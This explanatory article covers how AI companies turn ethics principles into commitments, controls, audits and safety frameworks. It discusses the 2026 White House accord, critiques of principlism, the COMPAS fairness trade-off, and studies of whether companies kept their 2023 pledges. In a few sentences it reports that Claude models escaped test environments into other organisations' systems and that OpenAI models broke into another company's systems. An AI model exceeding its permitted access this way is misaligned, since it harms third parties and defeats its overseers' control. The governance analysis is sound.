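# From AI ethics principles to working practice: internal audits, safety research and openness with regulators at AI companies

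## What ethics principles, commitments, controls and audits are

An AI ethics principle is a general statement of a value, such as fairness, privacy or safety, that a company says it will respect when it builds or sells artificial intelligence. Companies, governments and professional bodies have published many such statements since the late 2010s. Because a principle comes with no test, it is hard for anyone, including the company, to show whether the company has kept it. Critics call the worst case ethics washing, in which a company uses ethical statements to look responsible or deter regulation without changing its conduct.

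The usual remedy is to tie the principle to procedures that someone can check. Most of the vocabulary for these procedures comes from older fields such as accounting and banking, and a recent two-page agreement uses nearly all of it. On 29 September 2026, executives of six technology companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI business) signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor that checks them again, and a board committee that hears from everyone and makes sure problems get fixed.

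### The basic terms

A **voluntary commitment** is a public promise to do something specific that no law requires. "We will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026" is a commitment, whereas "We value safety" is a principle. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies have made this commitment about auditors. From 1 January 2027, anyone who knows the facts can say whether a given company kept it.

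A **safety framework** brings many such promises together in a published policy on which severe risks a company tests for and what it does when a test result is worrying. Most companies that publish these frameworks are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that covers cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A framework also adds an if-then structure to the promises. If a model turns out to be capable of a certain harm, the company must put certain protections in place. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) notes that recent models had crossed thresholds for helping to develop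 weapons of mass destruction, which triggered stronger protections under their developers' frameworks. However, each company sets its own thresholds and can rewrite them.

A **control** is a concrete measure meant to prevent or detect a failure, such as a required second review before anyone changes a safety filter. Unlike a framework, which is a document, a control requires someone in the company to act at a particular time. The official definition in the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Glossary Comparison* (2024) is broader and covers any action by managers, the board or others that manages risk and makes the organisation more likely to reach its goals. Gomez and colleagues sort what an auditor of an AI company might examine into three levels. Some controls act on the model itself, like a classifier that blocks harmful answers. Others protect the systems around it, for instance by logging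 use or limiting who can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Others govern decisions, such as who may approve a release, who may override a refusal to release, and how a safety problem is escalated to someone with the power to act on it.

The people who run a company's controls are badly placed to judge whether they work. **Internal audit** is a unit inside the company that checks whether risk management works. It is independent of the managers it examines and reports to the board, and a formal charter sets out its mandate and reporting lines. Many organisations describe this arrangement as the three lines model, in which operating teams manage risk, specialist teams oversee them, and internal audit checks both. According to Gomez and colleagues, internal auditing dates to the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies, finance and the public sector.

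A team that attacks a model before release to find its weaknesses is easy to mistake for internal audit. Its work is useful, but it is a control, which an internal auditor would examine along with the rest. The 2026 accord is a little unclear on this distinction. In September the companies agreed to an internal team that checks whether controls operate as intended, which sounds like internal audit. But in Stan's list of the dates they agreed in December, the team's job is to "monitor model safety". A team that only monitors models would be another control, and the company would still need someone to check it.

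An **external audit** is an examination by people outside the company, against stated criteria and using non-public evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power that went into a model. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the company that runs it. Both require non-public evidence, because an outsider with an ordinary account can learn a good deal about how a chatbot behaves but almost nothing about who approved its release or what the internal tests found. Companies already commission outside testing from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, but Gomez and colleagues found that it mostly concerned particular capabilities, with little evidence that it covered governance or compliance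 with the company's own safety framework.

Stated criteria matter as much as access, because an auditor can only compare what is with what should be if someone has written down the latter. Manheim and colleagues distinguish AI standards, audit standards and regulatory oversight, which discussions of AI auditing tend to conflate. AI standards set out what systems, or the companies selling them, must do. Audit standards set out how auditors should do their work. Regulatory oversight enforces the law, with or without audits. Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing but concede that it needs a meaningful set of safety standards to audit against and strong incentives to comply with them.

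An audit produces **assurance**, an evidence-backed statement that governance, risk management or controls are adequate. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI companies. At the lowest, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, auditors see more non-public information and look at the company as a whole. Only at the fourth could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judge the top two levels not yet feasible. Readers therefore learn little from hearing that a company "passed an audit" unless they also know the level of assurance and the criteria used.

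### Three senses of "obligation"

Arguments about what AI companies owe the public often go wrong because "obligation" has three meanings, and different people can enforce each.

A **moral obligation** holds whether or not anyone has promised anything. Most people would say a company should not expose strangers to serious danger for profit, even if it never signed a pledge and no statute covers the case. No institution enforces this obligation. Pressure to meet it comes from conscience, employees, and customers and journalists who object publicly. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, doubts that this is enough, because companies fear for their reputation only while the public is paying attention, and employees who act on conviction often suffer serious personal consequences.

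A **self-imposed obligation** is one a company creates for itself, by making a public promise or writing a purpose into its charter. The company, through its board, is the main enforcer. What others can do about a breach depends on the form of the promise. A corporate charter may give directors or shareholders grounds to object, and a contract lets the other party sue. If the promise is only a statement on a website, the public can do little more than point out the breach, although US consumer-protection regulators can sometimes treat a false public promise as deception.

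A **legal obligation** comes from law and applies whether or not the company agrees with it. Regulators and courts can enforce it with fines, orders or damages.

Trump described the 2026 accord as "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no mechanism to enforce it. In the terms above, the accord is a self-imposed obligation backed only by moral pressure.

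The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a mixed case. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs must assign responsibility for checking how it manages severe risks, and must ensure that the results reach its board or an equivalent body. The code is meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign.

### One principle, from top to bottom

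An invented company can show how principles, commitments, controls and audits fit together. It begins with the sentence "our systems will be safe" and picks one danger from the accord. The signatories would work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Mascellino writes that by September 2026 Anthropic had reported four such cases, in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and into other organisations' systems without authorisation.

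| Step | At the invented company |
|---|---|
| Principle | "Our systems will be safe." |
| Commitment | Before every release, the company will test whether the model tries to enter computer systems that it has no permission to use. |
| Control | The head of testing runs this test on the final version of the model, in a sealed network, at least ten working days before release. A manager outside the product team must sign the result before the release can go ahead. |
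| Record | A log entry for each test: model version, date, settings, number of intrusion attempts, signature, and any exception with the name of whoever allowed it. |
| Check of the record | Twice a year an internal auditor lists every release, looks for the matching log entry, compares the versions and reports to the board's committee. |

Suppose the auditor lists twelve releases but finds only eleven log entries, two of which show that the team tested an older version than the one it released. Auditors call each of these gaps between the criteria and what happened a finding. The committee can now ask who will fix the problem and by when. The auditor started from the list of releases rather than the test log because the log doesn't show tests that nobody ran. Brundage and colleagues describe a larger version of this difficulty, which they call the completeness problem, in which an auditor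 working at high levels of assurance has to confirm that the company has left out nothing important.

The check is possible because the auditor never had to decide what "safe" means, but this also makes the first step, from principle to commitment, a weak one. Safety covers many dangers, and a company could choose one that its models are unlikely to present and then carry out every later step perfectly. Each step from a principle to something more specific needs its own justification because, as Mittelstadt argues, broad agreement on a principle doesn't extend to the specific requirements people derive from it.

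The next link breaks when a commitment has no owner or no deadline. The accord's four commitments had no deadlines in September, but the companies accepted some in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet its commitment by hiring an auditor on time and still have no completed audit a year later.

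A control can also run exactly as designed and still fail to catch the danger. For example, the intrusion test may be too easy, or the model may behave differently once customers connect it to their own software. The company then needs better tests rather than better procedure. Those tests come from safety research, which aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm rather than more capable. Some danger will remain even after the company has done what it planned. Auditors call this residual risk, and someone senior should knowingly accept it.

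Records can also be unreliable. The people who keep them may be the people they would embarrass, and unless the system timestamps signatures, one added the day after a release looks much like one added the day before. Escalation can fail even when the record is accurate, for example when a bad result is logged but goes no further than a manager who wants to launch.

Outsiders will rarely see the log. At best they get a risk report, which is a company's written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its current models are. Sometimes they can't see the criteria either. In August 2026 the White House was drafting a voluntary framework for vetting frontier models before release, and Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the text. Without the text, the public could not tell whether a company was following the framework.

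### A short chronology

The wave of principles ran from about 2016 to 2019. Mittelstadt cites a count of at least 84 initiatives that had published statements of AI ethics by the end of that period. An expert group advising the European Commission proposed four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, an early call for external audit published in April 2020, proposed giving third-party auditors secure access to private information so that they could check developers' claims. It acknowledged that nobody had yet established techniques for doing this.

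Governments began to broker pledges in 2023. Seven companies made the first set in July, under the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more joined on 12 September (White House, 2023). In May 2024, around the time of a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic had already published its framework in September 2023 and OpenAI in December. Google DeepMind published its own in the same month as the Seoul pledges.

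Binding law came after that. The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. The White House accord followed on 29 September 2026, and the White House published its first deadlines on 3 December.

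## Why ethics principles are said to be insufficient

Critics of AI ethics principles argue that a company can endorse fairness and safety without changing what it does. Few object to the values themselves. Brent Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, set out the case that principles are insufficient systematically in 2019, and much of the later criticism builds on his work.

Mittelstadt argued that principles alone will not guarantee ethical AI. The published AI principles had converged on something close to the four principles of medical ethics, which are respect for patients' autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Medicine has had some success with reasoning from these principles, an approach that philosophers call principlism, but Mittelstadt said this success depended on four conditions that AI development lacked. Doctors share an aim and owe duties to their patients,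 their profession has a long history and settled norms, it has proven methods for translating principles into practice, and courts and professional bodies can hold doctors to account.

The argument rests on a comparison with one other field, medicine, so it doesn't show that each support is necessary. Medicine's own scandals suggest that the supports aren't sufficient either. The conclusion is also modest, since hardly anyone has claimed that a list of principles could guarantee anything. But Mittelstadt used the argument to warn that companies' declarations gave policymakers a reason not to regulate, and that reason is good only if the declarations change what companies do. His premises describe the industry in 2019, and some may no longer hold.

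### Shared aims and duties

A doctor and a patient both want the patient to get well, and the law gives the doctor a fiduciary duty to act in the patient's best interests. AI development has nobody in the patient's position. The developer that sells a credit-scoring model, the bank that buys it and the applicant the bank turns down all want different things, and the developer's managers owe their fiduciary duties to shareholders.

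This gap has narrowed at two of the largest developers. OpenAI restructured in October 2025 under conditions set by Delaware and California. Delaware's conditions, listed in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025), require directors of the for-profit company to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) puts the same duty in the company's certificate of incorporation.

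For one class of decisions, then, the usual order of loyalties is reversed. But the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a person harmed by a model can do little to enforce a duty owed to everyone. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, also found weaknesses in the nonprofit that is supposed to oversee the company. As of September 2026, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, and there was no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff for oversight.

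Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a trust chooses four of its seven directors and can stop company decisions. In Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses the sale of Twitter to explain the appeal of such a charter. In 2022 Elon Musk offered so much for the company that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit charter is an attempt to avoid putting directors in that position. However, other experts told Ortutay that Anthropic's structure gives it wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Google, Meta and Nvidia, which signed the same White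 House accord as Anthropic, are not public benefit corporations.

### History and norms

Medicine acquired its norms slowly, and often after disasters. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, took a paternalistic view in which the doctor maximised benefits and minimised harms. Respect for the patient's own choices came much later. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazis' experiments on people, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Because of this history, doctors today can say fairly precisely what negligent treatment looks like. Mittelstadt found no comparable account of a good AI developer. Developers come from many disciplines, work in large teams where nobody understands the whole system, and may never learn whom their choices have harmed.

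Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, but the EU and California laws that have since come into force regulate companies and do not require individual developers to be licensed. Failures do lead to revisions. Not For Private Gain notes that after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI said it would update its safety framework. But that update would change only OpenAI's own document, whereas the Nuremberg Code became a standard for medical researchers in general.

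### Methods for turning principles into practice

Doctors follow hospital policies that already reflect principles such as "do good", look to precedents from similar cases, and take hard cases to an ethics committee, so they rarely have to work out a treatment from the principle alone. In 2019 the nearest equivalents in AI were design methods that bring values and affected people into the development process. Mittelstadt objected that researchers had tried these methods mostly in universities, where they had no product launch deadlines, and that the methods could start a discussion about values without showing whether the finished product reflected them.

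More methods for applying principles now exist. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) takes two from medical ethics. Specification narrows a principle to fit a type of case, and balancing determines which principle takes priority when two conflict, subject to six conditions any trade-off must meet. In *From AI ethics principles to practices*, Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024) propose a three-step procedure for defence, in which an independent ethics board interprets the principles and draws criteria from them. Safety frameworks do something similar for severe risks.

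It is still difficult to show that methods for putting ethics principles into practice work. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) describes software practitioners who generally know the principles but struggle to apply them, partly because principles conflict and nothing establishes which should take precedence. Companies have probably made the most progress on dangers they can test for directly, such as a model breaking into computer systems. They have more difficulty when people disagree about what the key word in a principle means, and "fair" is the best-studied example.

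### What "fair" leaves open

Some American courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica concluded that one such tool, COMPAS, was biased against Black defendants because, among people who did not reoffend, it had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both sides' figures were correct and that no adjustment to the tool could have satisfied both sides.

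Her proof is a single equation with four quantities, each of which one can work out separately for every group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that goes on to reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high risk who do reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who do reoffend but whom the tool misses.

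Northpointe's reading of fairness, predictive parity, requires the same PPV in both groups. ProPublica's reading, error rate balance, requires the same FPR and the same FNR. The equation ties them together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a tool has the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) in two groups, but the share of people who reoffend (p) differs, its false positive rate (FPR) has to differ too. The tool correctly flags a share (1 − FNR) of the people who reoffend, and it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Multiplying these two numbers by p/(1 − p) gives the share of people who don't reoffend but are wrongly flagged, which is the FPR.

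A hypothetical tool assesses 1,000 people from each of two groups, with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.2 in both. Half of group A would reoffend, compared with a fifth of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| People who would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
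| PPV | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| FPR | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

A judge can trust a high-risk rating equally in either group, which is a reasonable meaning of "fair". But among people who would never have reoffended, those in group A are four times as likely to receive that rating as those in group B, which is just as reasonably called unfair.

The company could equalise the false positive rates, but the tool would then make more errors in one of the groups. Suppose the company requires stronger evidence to flag people in group A, so that only 25 of the 500 who wouldn't reoffend are wrongly flagged. With PPV still at 80%, the tool makes only 100 correct flags and misses 400 of the 500 who would reoffend. Alternatively, the company could flag more people in group B. If this raised the false positive rate there to 20% and the tool still caught the same 160 people,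 half of its flags in group B would be wrong. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or every flag is correct. Neither was true in Chouldechova's data, where the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

The better reading depends on what happens to the people the tool flags. If a high-risk rating adds a year to a sentence, people in group A who wouldn't have reoffended will serve 1.8 months more on average than their counterparts in group B, because 12 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 1.8. If the rating brings extra help instead, a wrong flag does much less damage. A company that sells a general-purpose system may not know which use its customers intend.

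A fairness principle still rules out some things, such as a tool that does worse for one group on every measure. But ProPublica and Northpointe could both have signed the same principle in good faith, and an auditor couldn't have said which of them was breaking it until someone had chosen a measure. Mittelstadt argues that broad agreement on words like "fairness" and "dignity" can hide this kind of disagreement.

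### No penalty for breach

One reason ethics principles are said to be insufficient is that breaking them carries little penalty. A negligent doctor can lose a lawsuit and a medical licence, but in 2019 the main professional associations in computing could at most expel a member, who could go on working as before. Companies had even less to fear. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus for investors, but Ortutay notes that the motto was not legally binding.

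Of Mittelstadt's four gaps, the lack of legal accountability has narrowed the most, because frontier developers now have legal duties in the EU and California. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI faces penalties under California law if it breaches the governance framework it wrote to comply with that law, but calls the framework a narrower and weaker version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI still writes much of the text it can be penalized for breaching. These laws also mostly concern severe risks, so a frontier developer that breaks a promise about something else, such as explaining its models' decisions, may face no consequence.

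Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that merely having a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour at work. Codes made a difference only where organisations enforced them and built them into their culture.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether a code of ethics changes the decisions software developers make. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest professional bodies in computing, intends its code as a basis for ethical decisions. The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals, most of them over 40, and asked each to imagine joining a fictional company as lead developer. They told a randomly chosen group (29 students and 49 professionals) that the company's culture was based on the ACM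 code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards.

Everyone then responded to the same 11 dilemmas, which came from questions on a programmers' forum, an earlier study of business students and recent scandals. For each one, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one dilemma, based on a dispute between Waymo and Uber over self-driving car software, developers could take confidential data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office. Among professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 5 of 49 would have taken the data home, compared with 6 of 56 who hadn't seen it. Among both students and professionals, the researchers found no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 dilemmas between those who had seen the code and those who hadn't.

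However, the experiment had only about fifty professionals in each group, so a shift of ten percentage points in their answers would probably not have reached statistical significance. Participants also reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do under pressure from a manager. The comparison group had heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured what a detailed code adds to a vague statement. In other fields, several studies found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, while others found no effect. Overall, the evidence suggests that a single exposure to a code, without enforcement, has at most a modest effect on developers' decisions.

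McNamara and colleagues also tested whether knowing about a real scandal changes developers' decisions. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and cheat on them. Nineteen students recognised the story, and none was willing to write the cheating software. Students who didn't mention the story were significantly more willing. Knowledge of the scandal wasn't randomly assigned, so students who follow the news may just be more careful. But it would fit Mittelstadt's account of medicine if developers learned more from a notorious failure than from a list of principles.

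### Minimum viable ethics

Many companies have hired people to apply their principles. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 of these people at eight American technology companies between February and July 2023. Several of the companies had serious procedures, including requirements that product teams submit documentation and go through reviews before release, but the ethics staff usually lacked authority over the launch.

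One interviewee, whose company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, said the team was told that a high-priority product would ship in three months and "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." Interviewees generally found it easier to measure a problem than to get it fixed, because measurement doesn't put anyone's schedule at risk. One had added a fairness metric to the company's system for testing product changes, but found it harder to get people to act on it. At another company, an ethics team wanted to block certain sensitive uses of a generative AI product. The product team kept those uses because it considered them a selling point, but accepted the ethics team's advice on other parts of the system as a compromise.

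Ethics staff got their way when they could show that the law required a change, that it would improve the product, or that it would end a public relations crisis. The legal argument was the strongest. If a single lawyer called something a requirement, one interviewee said, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Work that matters morally but doesn't fit one of these arguments tends to go undone. To concentrate on compliance, some teams had dropped work on explaining decisions to users. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result minimum viable ethics, after the "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product that a company can launch.

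The study is one-sided because the researchers interviewed ethics staff but not the product managers who overruled them. Some interviewees thought product managers should have the last word, because a product also has to be useful and affordable. The interviews predate the current laws and most safety frameworks, and the companies were social media and business software firms.

At OpenAI, at least, a safety committee of the nonprofit's board now has the authority that these interviewees lacked. Under Delaware's conditions, it can halt even a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. Not For Private Gain quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee has formally requested a delay twice. The dates and reasons aren't public. The committee's remit is safety and security, so a fairness team would still have to rely on persuasion.

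### Ethics washing

Critics who accuse companies of ethics washing argue that principles influence regulators and the public, even if they have little other effect. A company gives up nothing by signing a code without enforceable obligations, as Mittelstadt observes, but its reputation improves immediately. The scholar Wagner, quoted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), warned that much of the ethics debate seemed to be about helping private companies avoid regulation.

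To prove ethics washing, a critic needs to show that a company made an ethical claim and didn't change its conduct. Only the claim is public, so researchers tend to study that. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, collected 424 articles published on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025 and found the word "ethics" or a related word in only 16. The article that used these words most was about a new compliance officer who had once been chief ethics officer at Uber. "Safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. Of the 52 research articles that OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety", seven used the word "ethics" in the text.

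Wilfley and colleagues connect this to ethics washing, because companies can favour procedural words such as "safety" over more political ones such as "justice". But word counts are weak evidence about conduct. They may even weaken the simplest version of the charge, since a company can hardly disguise its conduct with a word it almost never uses. If OpenAI is ethics washing, it is doing so by talking about "safety", and outsiders can at least ask which safety tests it ran.

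Some critics are more confident than the evidence about conduct warrants. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) reports little sign that ethics frameworks have changed the design of AI systems, but it cites Mittelstadt's own 2019 paper for this. The 2025 paper also cites surveys in which developers understand at least some of the ethical issues in their work and feel pressure to put performance first.

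That pressure could also weaken ethical oversight at a company that published its principles sincerely. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, uses "ethics suppression" to describe real ethical oversight losing its influence as competition speeds up. Reviews get shorter, and ethics teams become advisers whose advice the company can skip. Frimpong applied the idea to Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft but worked from public documents, which can reveal resignations and disputes but not what happened in launch meetings. Still, the remedy depends on whether the company is sincere. Exposure might embarrass a company that is only pretending, but a well-meaning company in a hurry needs someone with the power to stop a launch.

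### What principles are good for

In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) goes further than Mittelstadt and calls the principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. Mittelstadt wanted companies and researchers to specify the principles through case studies of real systems, alongside independent audits and binding accountability, and never proposed dropping them. He also wanted critics to look at organisations and business models rather than individual developers. Most of the field seems closer to his position than to Munn's. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) reports that many AI ethicists now regard a focus on high-level principles as insufficient at best. Principles could still do some good on that view, and their defenders make three main claims.

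A published principle gives outsiders something to hold a company to. In its Charter, for example, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project is safety-conscious and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by this promise and to explain how it would carry it out. But how well this works depends on the wording. People could see whether OpenAI had stopped competing and started helping, but it is hard to tell when a company has broken a principle like "don't be evil".

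Defenders also point out that principles can become law. As a condition of OpenAI's restructuring, Delaware required the new company to use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, so a text OpenAI had written for itself became part of its terms with a state. In Europe, the work of the Commission's expert group on trustworthy AI informed the AI Act. But principles can also delay law if legislators see them as a reason to wait. The first binding duties for frontier developers arrived about six years after the wave of principles ended, and nobody can say how much sooner they would have come otherwise. Vague laws can have the same weakness as vague principles. Ahlawat and colleagues warn, from the history of privacy law, that when legislators leave terms undefined, companies' own staff decide what counts as compliance, and courts may come to accept the existence of a procedure as proof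 that it works.

The best defence of principles is that rule-writers can't anticipate everything a new model might do, and someone who understands the purpose of a rule will handle a surprise better than someone who knows only its text. With informed consent in medicine, for example, a doctor who believes in patients' autonomy makes sure the patient understands the options, while a doctor who merely has to follow the rule may collect a signature and move on. Principles can shape what professionals notice and what they would be ashamed to do, which a checklist can't replace.

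This is true, but it assumes much of what Mittelstadt found missing. Doctors learn to respect autonomy over years of training, among colleagues who would object if they ignored it and under boards that can end their careers. A developer who reads a company's principles in the first week of a new job has had roughly as much exposure to ethics guidance as McNamara and colleagues gave their participants.

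## Whether AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

Outsiders can check a specific promise more easily than a principle. If a company promised to reward people for finding flaws in its models, for instance, they can check whether it runs such a scheme. AI companies have made many promises of this kind to governments since 2023. They have also made some on their own, such as OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety research. They have sometimes rewritten these, as Anthropic has with its safety framework.

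AI companies have a mixed record of keeping their promises to governments. Six of the largest have public evidence of keeping about three quarters of the commitments they made to the White House in 2023, and the other signatories have such evidence for about two fifths of theirs. Outsiders know much less about what any of these companies did but didn't publish.

### The 2023 White House commitments

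Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies, namely the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The companies had promised to:

- test their models for dangerous behaviour, using both their own staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with governments and other companies
- protect model weights from theft
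- reward outsiders who find flaws
- make AI-generated audio and images recognisable
- report publicly on what their models can and can't do
- do research on risks to society
- support work on problems such as climate change and cancer

The three-page White House text gave no criteria for judging whether a company had kept any of these promises, so the researchers split it into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each in the text's own words. For example, they split the commitment on risks to society into four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They then wrote criteria for each indicator. A company "empowers" its trust and safety team if its documents identify such a team and indicate that the team has adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

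The researchers read the companies' blog posts, technical reports, policies and safety frameworks up to the end of 2024, and used an AI search tool to look for documents they had missed. They ignored leaks and news reports. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, 480 scores each, and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team discussed the rest. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so 76% is decent agreement, but the scores are still somewhat uncertain. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments. If two researchers with the same documents disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, companies and the public will probably disagree at least as often.

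The average score was 53%, and no company got full marks. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance partly meant to help companies keep such commitments. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

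The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 45%. The first group's two extra months can't explain much of that gap, because both groups had over 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the pledge may have changed these companies less than their scores suggest.

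The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure.) The low scores are worrying because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. But explaining defences in detail also helps thieves, so some of these companies may protect their weights well without saying so. The researchers point out that others hardly develop models at all and have few weights to protect.

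The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%, and eight companies scored zero. A company's silence is much stronger evidence of inaction here, because a reward that nobody knows about attracts no reports, and a company that offers one has good reason to advertise it. Salesforce advertised a reward programme but lost the point because it didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Public reporting was the only commitment that was itself a promise to publish, so a company that stays silent has broken it. A single average over all eight commitments combines scores for which silence has different meanings.

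Some individual results are more informative than the totals. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams. OpenAI scored highest overall but did not show this, which fits complaints from ethics staff at other companies that they lacked authority over launches. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which is unsurprising because doing so also advertises the models.

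The scoring was generous in places. Eight of the companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they made no models that produce either. Without those points, the average would fall from 53% to about 50%. The researchers also credited constructive steps even when a company did something else that worked against those steps. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

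The study's larger limitation is that it measured disclosure rather than conduct. A company could have kept a promise in private and scored zero, or published a policy that its staff ignored and scored full marks. The researchers also had no baseline from before the pledge, so they couldn't tell which practices it caused. An earlier inquiry by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä also had to rely largely on the companies' own accounts. In 2024 she asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues summarise her findings as showing that the companies had adopted technical measures such as adversarial testing and watermarks, and had spent money on safety research, but showed less progress on sharing information and public reporting.

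So the study doesn't support the claim that AI companies broke half their promises, though its average score might suggest that. It does give good reason to fault the design of the pledge, which included no way to monitor what companies did. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been met, fit each company's role in the industry, and require public reports, for instance six months after signing. They praise a page on which Anthropic lists each of its commitments next to the actions it has taken. They also disagree with some of the companies' claims. Meta, for example, said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave points only for sharing beyond what was already public.

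### Company reports and independent scorecards

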